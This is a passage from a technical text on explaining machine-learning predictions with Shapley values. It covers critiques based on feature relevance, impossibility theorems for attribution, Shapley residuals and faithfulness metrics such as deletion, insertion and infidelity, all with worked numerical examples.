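The lender could explain the decision instead of the score by setting v(S) to 1 if the score reaches 7 and to 0 otherwise. Only {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} reach 7, so the Shapley values become 1/2, 0 and 1/2. By these values, the approval depends equally on features 1 and 3 and not on feature 2. They still don't give the effect of removing a feature, since losing the guarantor would reverse the approval and lower v by 1, not 1/2.

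### Irrelevant features with large attributions

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue that exact Shapley values can mislead people even about which features matter to a decision. They compare the values with a definition of relevance taken from logic. Let κ(x) be the class that a classifier gives to the input x. A set S of features is sufficient for this class if every input that shares x's values on S gets the same class:

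κ(z) = κ(x) for every input z with z_S = x_S

A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Without minimality, every feature would count as relevant, because the set of all features is always sufficient. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be changed to alter the class. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep the class or to change it.

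If the lender's three features are all yes/no, the only minimal sufficient set for the approval is {1, 3}, which guarantees a score of at least 10. Feature 2 is irrelevant to the approval, although it adds 2 points to the score.

One of Huang and Marques-Silva's classifiers has three yes/no features and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. It returns class 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it returns class 3 if x₃ = 1, class 2 if only x₂ = 1, and class 0 if both are 0. The input to explain is (1, 0, 0), which gets class 1. The only minimal sufficient set is {1}, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. The value of a feature set S is the average class number over all inputs that agree with (1, 0, 0) on S. All inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional value functions are the same.

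| Features present | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 3/2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

Feature 1 lowers the average by 1/2 if it arrives first and by 1/4 if it joins feature 2. It changes nothing if it joins feature 3, and it raises the average by 1/2 if it arrives last. Its Shapley value is

1/3 × (−1/2) + 1/6 × (−1/4) + 1/6 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = −1/24

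The same calculation gives −4/24 for feature 2 and −7/24 for feature 3. The three values add up to −1/2, as efficiency requires, but the only relevant feature ranks last.

The weakness of this example is that it treats class labels as quantities. If the classes were types of loan, an average of 3/2 would mean nothing. Someone explaining a classifier would normally choose the probability of the predicted class as the output. That probability is 1 if feature 1 is present and 1/2 if it is absent, so the Shapley values become 1/2, 0 and 0, and the problem disappears.

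Other examples don't depend on the labels. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) describes a family of models with two yes/no features and a numerical output. One member returns 1 whenever x₁ = 1, −2 for the input (0, 0) and 2 for (0, 1). For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. The average output is 0.5 with no features known, 1 with feature 1 known and 1.5 with feature 2 known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.5 if it becomes known first and −0.5 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is exactly 0. Feature 2 has a Shapley value of 0.5, the entire difference between the model's output and the average.

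The same can happen in a classifier with only two classes. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) has an example with four yes/no features, which can be thought of as an alarm's power supply and three sensors. The alarm sounds if it has power and exactly one sensor is off. In the case to be explained, the power and all three sensors are on, so there is no alarm. Power is irrelevant because having all three sensors on guarantees no alarm, with or without power. With v(S) as the probability of an alarm, each sensor has a Shapley value of about −0.12 and power has 0.17, the largest in absolute value.

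### How often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines all 65,536 functions that turn four yes/no features into a yes/no output. It computes each feature's exact Shapley value and its relevance for all 16 inputs to each function.

| What happens for at least one input | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value | 99.67% |
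| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.90% |
| A relevant feature has zero while an irrelevant one does not | 3.96% |

These percentages count a function if at least one of its 16 inputs has the problem. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, or about 10%. Every irrelevant feature outranked every relevant one in a little over 1,500, or about 0.15%.

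Trained models are not a random sample of all possible functions, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined decision trees trained on six benchmark datasets with yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of inputs on three of the datasets. The problem therefore occurs in trained models as well as in specially designed functions, but its frequency varies greatly between models.

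Huang and Marques-Silva also prove that, for any number of features from four upwards, there is a function in which an irrelevant feature has the largest value. They give lower bounds on how many functions have each problem, but describe these bounds as fairly loose. For four features, their bound guarantees one function in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, whereas there were 40,448 in the enumeration. The theorem is little guide to how often users will meet the problem.

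### The comparison of SHAP with exact values

Huang and Marques-Silva had first tested whether the SHAP software reproduces exact Shapley values. They converted the six decision trees into logical circuits, for which an algorithm can compute exact values efficiently, and explained 3,200 inputs. SHAP's values never matched the exact ones, so they compared the two feature rankings. The rankings were identical for 113 inputs, or 3.53%. More than 70% of the inputs had over four pairs of features in the wrong order, and almost 30% had over eight.

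Both calculations were meant to use the same value function. The exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, so SHAP was given a uniform sample of inputs from each tree as data. When features are independent, marginal and conditional values are equal, so it doesn't matter which the software estimates. But unless a finite sample contains every input equally often, it is only approximately uniform, and the value functions match only approximately. The largest trees had ten features and therefore 1,024 coalitions, few enough for an estimator to evaluate them all. An estimator that did so would have no error from sampling coalitions, and any disagreement with the exact values would come from the background data. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the estimation error that the benchmarks of estimators measure.

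Requiring the complete order to match is also a strict test. Nearly all the inputs had nine or ten features, which form 36 or 45 pairs, so a random ranking would have 18 or 22.5 pairs in the wrong order on average. For about 95% of the inputs, the SHAP ranking had at most 12 pairs in the wrong order. The SHAP rankings contained many errors but were clearly related to the exact ones.

### Disputing the definition of relevance

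Anyone can check the arithmetic in these examples, so the disagreement is about whether relevance is the right standard. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the reply that two measures of importance may simply differ. They answer that irrelevant features should have no importance because they are not part of any minimal explanation or any minimal change that alters the class. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. That statement is true if "influence" means changing v for some coalition, as in the dummy axiom, but not if it means relevance.

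The alarm example shows that a feature can be irrelevant by the definition and still affect how easily the output could change. When the power is on, switching off any one sensor sets off the alarm, but without power no change to the sensors would. Power's Shapley value is positive because knowing that the power is on doubles the probability of an alarm as long as some sensor's state is unknown. A user who takes account of the signs will not give power as a reason for the silence, since its attribution points towards an alarm, but one who ranks features by absolute value will list it first. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that the positive sign is also misleading, because a reader may think that power can help change the current output. The power is already on, and switching it off would leave the alarm silent.

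Relevance also treats all possible inputs equally, so a single input that breaks the guarantee makes a set insufficient, even if that input combines features in a way that never occurs in the data. The definition doesn't distinguish a feature that matters for half of all inputs from one that matters for a handful. Minimal sufficient sets are useful for finding what guarantees a decision, but something like a Shapley value is better for finding what moves the average output.

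### A new value function

Huang and Marques-Silva criticize the value function more than Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue that some coalitions should not count in explaining a prediction. *The Explanation Game* addresses this by keeping the formula and defining v(S) as 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. A feature then gets credit only for turning an insufficient set into a sufficient one. An irrelevant feature never does this, so its value is 0. A relevant feature completes at least one minimal sufficient set, so its exact value is always positive.

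With this value function, the classifier with numbered classes has Shapley values of 1, 0 and 0. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and power gets 0. The values for the loan approval are 1/2, 0 and 1/2, the same as those from explaining the decision with a baseline of 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* reports that the change avoids all the known unsatisfactory cases, and also proposes a new definition.

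The repaired values contain less information about the output. None of them can be negative, so they can't show that a feature counted against the decision. They always add up to 1, whether the applicant passed the threshold by 5 points or by 0.1. For a numerical output, the user also has to choose how close two outputs must be to count as the same.

Sufficiency is also hard to check, because it must hold for every possible input. For large models, Marques-Silva and colleagues' program, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. It treats S as sufficient if no row in the sample matches x on S but gets a different prediction. This check is fast, but it can accept a set only because the sample happens to contain no counterexample. If every value in x is unique in the sample and only exact matches count, each feature looks sufficient by itself and gets a value of 1/d whatever the model does, the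 same failure that exact matching causes for conditional values. Accepting near matches reduces the problem, but the user must then choose how close a match has to be.

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, with both programs using the inputs that SHAP had sampled. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top of the list. The average was 0.84 on the iris flower data, 0.37 on the Adult income data, 0.05 on an insurance dataset called coil2000 and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. They take the low scores as evidence that SHAP's rankings mislead people. But the two programs use different value functions, so they would disagree even if neither made any errors. The scores show that the choice of value function matters a great deal in practice, and a reader who rejects relevance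 as the standard has no reason to blame SHAP for the difference.

### What attributions reveal about changing an input

The applicant with the guarantor wanted to know how the model would respond to a change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, exact attributions can be useless for such questions. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

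- Completeness: this is another name for the efficiency axiom.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Baseline and marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. Conditional Shapley values lack this kind of linearity when features are correlated. In the earlier example with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, the conditional value of x₂ was 0.4, even though its own function is zero. When features are independent, conditional values equal marginal values, so the theorem applies to them too.

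The baseline distribution must also include some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of x that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour near x with many different piecewise linear shapes further away. Neural networks of reasonable size with the common ReLU activation are rich enough, because they can represent any piecewise linear function.

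A model with one feature is enough to show the mechanism. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and take two possible models:

- f(x) = 3x
- g(x) = 9x up to x = 1/2, and 6 − 3x after that

Both models return 0 at the baseline and 3 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 3 in both. Raising x slightly above 1 increases f and decreases g, so someone who sees only the attribution can't tell whether the output would rise or fall. Adding functions of other features to the models doesn't change this, since linearity keeps this feature's attribution at 3.

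Bilodeau and colleagues describe the user's task as a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model's output rises with the feature near x, and the alternative that the output falls. After seeing the attributions, the user rejects the null hypothesis with some probability, which may be 0 or 1. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it across all models for which the alternative is true.

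In the theorem, guessing means ignoring the attributions and rejecting with some probability r, which gives a specificity of 1 − r and a sensitivity of r, adding up to 1. A user who looks at the attributions must still treat f and g the same way, because their attributions are identical. If this user rejects with probability r, f limits specificity to at most 1 − r, and g limits sensitivity to at most r. The sum still can't exceed 1, so a user with 90% specificity has at most 10% sensitivity.

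Conversely, two models can have different attributions even if they behave identically near the input. A model that equals 3x near the input but returns 2 at the baseline has an attribution of 1, although it responds to small changes in the input exactly as f does.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that a positive attribution is a bad guide for most models in use. If all the possible models were linear, g would not be among them, and the sign of the attribution would reveal the direction. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that complete and linear methods can also fail on average, in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. They find that simpler methods, such as the gradient at x, are often more reliable for questions about small changes.

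They give a medical example of the inference they warn against. A study of clinical trials used Shapley values to assess the criteria for admitting patients, and concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it is for features with more than a few possible values and a criterion is either applied or dropped. But a zero can also be misleading for yes/no features. In the two-feature model with outputs of −2, 1 and 2, feature 1 had a value of zero because contributions of 0.5 and −0.5 cancelled out.

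Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. The applicant needs one extra run, with x₃ set to 0, to learn that the score would be 6. Questions about a range of changes or about several features need more runs, but this is often practical, since estimating the Shapley values also takes many runs.

### Kumar and colleagues' objections

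Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues questioned both the mathematics and the purpose of these explanations in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They argue, in part, that marginal and conditional values both have serious drawbacks. With conditional values, for example, a feature's importance depends on which other features are included. If the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, then x₁ gets half the attribution it would get alone. Adding another copy reduces its share to a third, although the predictions stay the same. Kumar and colleagues argue that attempts to fix such problems add complications, such as the need to reason about causes.

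Kumar and colleagues also question whether an additive division suits a model that isn't additive. The axioms guarantee that the numbers add up, but not that an average over coalitions means anything to the person reading it. People who ask for an explanation often want to know why they got one outcome instead of another, or what they could do about it, and Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't serve either purpose. The guarantor example supports this argument, which is weaker for someone who wants to know how much each feature contributed to a total.

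### Shapley residuals

In *Shapley residuals* (2021), Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose a way to measure what the additive summary leaves out. They treat the coalitions as corners of a cube, with an edge from each coalition to every coalition formed by adding one feature. To analyse feature 3, they assign its marginal contribution to each edge that adds it, and 0 to all other edges. They then choose a number for each corner so that the differences along the edges fit these values by least squares. If the number at the empty coalition is set to 0, the number at the full coalition is the Shapley value of feature 3. The residual is the part of the edge values that no set of corner numbers can reproduce.

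In the lending model, feature 2 doesn't affect feature 3's contribution, so four edges are enough to show the calculation.

| Step | Value on the edge | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 without 1 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Add 3 after 1 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Add 1 without 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add 1 after 3 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

In the best fit, adding feature 3 and then feature 1 gives 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and adding feature 1 and then feature 3 gives −1.5 + 4.5 = 3. The total is the same in either order, so a single number can summarise it. In the original values, the total is 0 in one order and 6 in the other.

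The same four edges occur again with feature 2 present, so the squared residuals sum to 8 × 1.5² = 18. The squared edge values sum to 2 × 6² = 72, so the summary leaves out a quarter of that total. Feature 1's squared residuals also sum to 18, but its squared edge values sum to 232, so the summary leaves out only about 8%. Feature 2's residual is zero.

A residual is zero exactly when the feature makes the same contribution to every coalition. In that case, a user can subtract the attribution to find the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline. When the residual is large, this subtraction may be inaccurate, but the residual doesn't show which other features interact with this one. Computing the residual exactly requires v for every coalition, so it takes as much computation as the exact Shapley values.

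Residuals do not detect the problem in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The models f and g have no interactions because they have only one feature, so both residuals are zero. The attribution of 3 correctly describes the change from the baseline to the input, but the output of g falls when x increases from 1.

### Users who need to divide a total

Some people do have to divide a total. Owners who pool their data and sell the result need shares that add up to the revenue. A risk manager may have to report how much each factor contributes to the gap between one loan's predicted loss and the average, in a table whose entries add up to that gap.

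Removal effects are unsuitable for this. In the lending model they are 10, 2 and 6, which add up to 18 instead of 12 because they count the interaction twice. The effects of adding each feature alone are 4, 2 and 0, which add up to 6 because they leave the interaction out. The Shapley values split the interaction equally and add up to 12. They are the only values that satisfy the four axioms for a given value function.

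The equal split is still a convention. A guarantor adds nothing to this lender's score unless feature 1 is present, so one could argue that feature 1 deserves more than half of the 6 points. The symmetry axiom rules this out because credit depends only on what each feature adds to v, and features 1 and 3 have identical roles in the interaction. Data owners can discuss whether that is fair before they agree to share revenue by the formula. The loan applicant has no stake in how the points are divided and needs to know only that the score without the guarantor is 6.

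## Testing attributions against the model's behaviour

Attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. To choose between explanations, developers can change the input and check whether the output changes as the attributions imply. These faithfulness tests need neither human participants nor reference Shapley values, but their results depend on which parts of the input the tester changes and what replaces them.

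### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two such tests for image classifiers in *RISE* (2018). A deletion test replaces pixels with a plain value such as grey, starting with the highest attribution, and records the predicted class's probability after each step. If the ranking is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the probability curve is small. An insertion test starts from an image with the pixel information removed and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

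The same tests work for tabular data. Let P_j be the set of the first j features in the ranking. With steps of width 1 and straight lines between the points,

deletion area = Σ from j = 1 to d of [ v(N∖P_{j−1}) + v(N∖P_j) ] / 2

insertion area = Σ from j = 1 to d of [ v(P_{j−1}) + v(P_j) ] / 2

In the three-feature example, f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ with input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0, the exact Shapley values are 7, 2 and 3, so the features rank in the order x₁, x₃, x₂.

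| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion area | Outputs during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 (exact) | 12, 2, 2, 0 | 10 | 0, 4, 10, 12 | 20 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12, 2, 0, 0 | 8 | 0, 4, 6, 12 | 16 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12, 10, 4, 0 | 20 | 0, 2, 2, 12 | 10 |

Deletion gives the ranking 2, 3, 1 a poor score, as it should, but it scores the wrong ranking 1, 2, 3 better than the exact one. This is because removing feature 3 changes nothing once feature 1 is gone, so removing feature 2 next gives a better score. Insertion correctly scores the exact ranking better than 1, 2, 3.

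In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) construct a similar example for insertion. They explain that a curve uses only one marginal contribution per feature, while the Shapley value averages over all of that feature's marginal contributions. Ranking by Shapley value is optimal if the model is additive, or is an increasing function of an additive model, as in logistic regression.

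*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which tests explanations of image classifiers, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. In the example, this gives 10 for the exact ranking, 8 for 1, 2, 3 and −10 for 2, 3, 1. The exact ranking scores highest because the difference is a sum of terms v(P_j) − v(N∖P_j), each of which is twice the odd part of v. As with paired sampling, this part is additive if v has no interactions above two-way, so sorting by Shapley value then always maximises the difference. This result requires the test to use the same baseline as the explanation, and three-way interactions can break it.

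In regression, the output at the baseline is often far from zero, so Hama and colleagues measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its ends. Random rankings don't necessarily score zero on this scale, so a score is hard to interpret without comparing it with theirs. In the example, the area under the line is 18, but the area under the curve averages 14 over the six possible rankings in both tests. On average, a random ranking therefore does 4 better than the line on deletion and 4 worse on insertion. In one experiment on particle collisions, random rankings averaged about 3.8 on insertion and −3.8 on deletion.

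The collision data had 16 features, few enough for Hama and colleagues to compute exact baseline Shapley values. These had the best average score of six methods on both tests, regardless of how the researchers chose the reference inputs. Integrated Gradients came close with much less computation. When the reference inputs were similar to the explained ones, its insertion score was 18.3, compared with 18.5 for the exact Shapley values.

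### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking, so attributions of (7, 2, 3) and (700, 2, 3) get the same scores. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which also tests the amounts. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give it as

infidelity = E[ ( Σᵢ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ]

Here I is a random change to the input, with Iᵢ the amount subtracted from feature i. The sum is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower scores are better. The formula multiplies each attribution by a change in the input, so each attribution must be an effect per unit of its feature. A Shapley value is an amount of output, so a tester should first divide it by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline. In the example,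 all these differences are 1.

Suppose the tester removes one or two of the three features, with all six possible sets equally likely. The table compares the exact Shapley values with the effects of removing each feature alone (10, 2 and 6).

| Features removed | Actual drop | Predicted by (7, 2, 3) | Predicted by (10, 2, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
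| 1 and 2 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 5 | 8 |

Both explanations have an infidelity of 6. The Shapley values make four errors of 3, and the removal effects make one error of 6. If the tester removes only one feature at a time, the infidelity of the removal effects falls to 0 and that of the Shapley values is still 6. If the tester makes very small changes to the input instead, the model's slopes have the lowest infidelity, and here they are also 10, 2 and 6.

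In the six-set test, the attributions (8.2, 3.2, 4.2) have the lowest possible infidelity, 2.4, but they add up to 15.6 instead of 12. Among attributions that add up to 12, the exact Shapley values have the lowest infidelity, because minimising infidelity under that constraint is the regression KernelSHAP solves. A tester who draws sets with KernelSHAP's weights is therefore scoring KernelSHAP on the quantity it minimises.

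### Inputs the model never saw

Removing features one at a time creates mixed inputs unlike anything in the training data. In the collision data, the square of an electron's transverse momentum equals the sum of the squares of two directional momenta, so replacing one of these numbers without the others describes a collision that can't happen. For one pair of collisions, Hama and colleagues found an insertion score above 150, about five times the average, because the model gave an extreme output for an artificial input created during the test. Both KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients had correctly identified the features responsible. The high score therefore reflected the model's actual behaviour, but on an input that no user would submit.

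One remedy is to choose a reference close to the input. For each collision, Hama and colleagues found the 20 nearest rows that differed from it in every feature and used the one whose prediction differed most.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how unusual the altered images are by comparing a network's internal representation of each image with its nearest neighbour among those of normal images. Deletion accumulated 80% of its area while the images were still fairly normal, whereas insertion did so while they were far from normal. The insertion test also ranked attribution methods in nearly the same order whichever replacement the researchers used. Picard and colleagues attribute this apparent strength to the abnormal starting image, since the methods that score best are those that bring the network back to familiar inputs in the fewest steps.

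They found no existing replacement values for pixels that removed information well without making the image abnormal. Even when an image contained only replacement values, the network usually predicted some class with confidence. Their own replacement is an image generated for each network so that the activations in its second-to-last layer are close to zero. This improves the trade-off, but it means each network is tested with different replacement values.

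### The choice of replacement value

Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with a ResNet50 classifier. Changing the value used to replace deleted pixels, for example from zero to noise or a local average, changed how the methods ranked on the deletion test.

The same problem occurs in a linear model. For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ with input (1, 10), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 3 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by 10, so x₂ matters more. Adding random noise with a mean of 0.5 changes the output by an average of 1.5 through x₁ and 0.5 through x₂, so x₁ matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, methods such as Integrated Gradients are optimal on deletion when features are replaced with zero, while methods based on the gradient alone are optimal when uniform noise is added. Shapley values with a zero baseline equal weight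 times input in a linear model, so they share the advantage of Integrated Gradients when the test uses zeros but not when it uses noise.

The same bias can favour one version of the Shapley value over another. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) predicts, on intuitive grounds, that estimates of marginal Shapley values will score better when the test ignores dependence between features, and that estimates of conditional values will score better when the test accounts for it. The LendingClub experiment, in which resetting features to their means favoured marginal values, fits this prediction. A deletion score can't determine which value function a user should choose, because the tester has already chosen one by deciding how to replace the deleted features.

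### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid strange inputs by retraining the model on them. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), ranks the features of every training and test row, replaces the top share t with an uninformative value, and trains a new model f_t on the altered data. With x^(t) for an altered test row and y for its correct answer, the score is

L(t) = average of loss( f_t(x^(t)), y ) over the test rows

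A good ranking makes L rise steeply as t grows. The replacement values are no longer out of distribution, since the model was trained on data that contains them, but this model is different from the one that needed explaining.

In the earlier example, the model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, although the two have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose the target is also x₁. Marginal Shapley values rank x₁ first, and replacing it with its mean gives the original model a mean squared error of 1. A retrained model can predict 0.8x₂, which reduces the error to 0.36. If the data also contained an exact copy of x₁, the retrained model's error would be 0, and x₁ would appear unimportant. The drop in error after retraining correctly shows that the data contain a substitute for x₁, but the original model doesn't use it.

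Hama and colleagues ran ROAR on the collision data and on house prices in Bangalore, removing from 10% to 100% of the features. For both KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, the loss rose in nearly a straight line as they removed more features, so removing the supposedly important ones raised it little more than removing the rest. Ranking by signed attributions, a control they expected to do worse, was nearly as good as ranking by absolute size. They suggest that either both methods failed to find the important features or other features could replace them. Redundancy is plausible in the collision data, where only eight of the 16 features are independent, but the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

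### Models with known contributions

Some models show each contribution in their own formula, so a tester doesn't have to remove anything. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, used models of the form

F(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x_Dⱼ)

where each fⱼ depends only on a group of features Dⱼ. Its output is the true contribution of that group.

Some earlier studies used the raw coefficients of a linear regression as the truth. Suppose the model is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, the input is (2, 10) and the feature means are 1 and 4. The exact marginal Shapley values are 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 and 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 3. A tester who took the coefficients as the truth would conclude that the second attribution was six times too large. Coefficients also change with a feature's units, but Shapley values don't. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive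 Predictors?* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each coefficient by its feature value, which gives 6 and 5 in this example. They then add the average contributions, 3 and 2, to the Shapley values, which also gives 6 and 5. LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, needs a different correction because it standardises the features first.

Interactions require another step because the formula gives one contribution per group of features, while the explanation gives one per feature. The MatchEffects algorithm links each group to the attributions that share a feature with it and compares totals within each linked set. In the three-feature example, it links 4x₁ and 6x₁x₃ to the attributions of features 1 and 3, so it checks only that these two add up to 10. The exact attributions (7, 2, 3) pass, but so do the (4, 2, 6) obtained from a single arrival order, so the test can't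 detect a bad division of credit within an interaction. Carmichael and Scheirer also report a score for how closely the groups match the explanation's features, which helps identify where this problem could occur but doesn't correct it.

One evaluation used 2,000 randomly generated formulas with independent features as models. KernelSHAP produced explanations for 91% of them and LIME for only 39%. Every method's errors grew with the number of features and interactions, and KernelSHAP had the lowest errors. The larger models that LIME managed to explain were simpler ones, which made LIME appear to improve as features were added.

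The tests on real data used additive spline models and additive neural networks. The error measure is the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The program SHAPR estimates conditional Shapley values.

| Data and model | LIME | KernelSHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, splines | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
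| Boston house prices, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, splines | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS reoffending risk, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO credit applications, splines | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO credit applications, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

The 2021 and 2023 papers contain the same results for real data, so they count as one piece of evidence. The definition of truth also favours KernelSHAP. In an additive model, exact marginal Shapley values add up to each group's contribution minus its average, so they would score a perfect 0. KernelSHAP's errors therefore come from its computation, and for that method the test measures estimation error. Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse. On real data, part of the reason is that conditional values share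 credit between correlated features, which counts as error under this test. This can't explain SHAPR's poor results on the random formulas, where the features were independent.

Carmichael and Scheirer note that the test can expose a poor method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. Most neural networks in use also have more complex interactions than the additive models used in the test. Developers can instead plant a known fault in an ordinary model, but this tests how well explanations support debugging.

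### Scrambling the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should normally change if someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Some maps hardly changed, and some looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier.

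*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* quantifies the check by computing attributions before and after adding random noise to the network's weights or replacing them, then averaging the Spearman rank correlation between the two sets over 100 images. A correlation near 1 suggests that the explanation depends mainly on the input.

Correct explanations can also fail this check. Suppose a linear model has weights (2, 1, 3), a baseline of 0 and the input (10, 1, 0.1). Its exact Shapley values are 20, 1 and 0.3. If scrambling changes the weights to (1, 3, 2), the exact values become 10, 3 and 0.2. Both explanations are exact, but their rank correlation is 1 because the large differences between the inputs outweigh the change in weights. By contrast, a program that returned random attributions would pass with a correlation near 0. For small models, a tester can calculate the exact values before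 and after scrambling and compare their correlation with the observed one.

### Agreement among the metrics

Two faithfulness metrics can disagree even without sampling error. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores for a set R of selected features:

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only R)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

A good set has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness. In the three-feature example, the exact top-2 set {1, 3} has a sufficiency of 12 − 10 = 2 and a comprehensiveness of 12 − 2 = 10. The wrong set {1, 2} has a sufficiency of 12 − 6 = 6 and a comprehensiveness of 12 − 0 = 12, so it scores worse than the exact set on sufficiency but better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

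They argue that the choice of metric should depend on the claim made in the explanation. American lenders, for example, must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Sufficiency is the relevant test if the lender claims that the listed features were enough to produce the score, and comprehensiveness is the relevant test if the lender claims that the score depended on them. The legal setting rules out some metrics but not all.

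Hama and colleagues found that the agreement between KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores depended on the reference rows. Across 2,000 collisions, the correlation between the two scores was 0.82 with similar reference rows, 0.59 with the average row and −0.28 with randomly chosen rows. The model and explanation method were the same throughout, so a tester could have reported strong agreement or mild disagreement depending on the reference they chose.

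Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared five established metrics with one of their own on 13 real datasets and four types of model. Their metric draws a curve for each feature by averaging its attributions at similar values of the feature, adds up the curves, and measures how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. An explanation can't score higher on this metric by describing interactions between features.

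For each of 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, one study ranked SHAP, LIME and two kinds of effect curve by its own metric and five others. The average rank correlation with its own metric was 0.43 for infidelity and 0.45 for faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of features and correlates the drop in output with the sum of their attributions. The correlation was between 0.00 and 0.04 for max-sensitivity, which measures how much attributions change when the input changes slightly, and for complexity and sparseness, which measure how far attributions concentrate on a few features. These figures don't show how well the five other metrics agree with one another.

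Selbæk and Hammer then damaged explanations on purpose, either by adding noise scaled to each curve's size or by shuffling a curve's values so that they were paired with the wrong feature values. They counted how often each metric gave the intact version a better score, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

| Metric | Noise at 0.5 times curve size | Noise at 2 times curve size | Shuffled |
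|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
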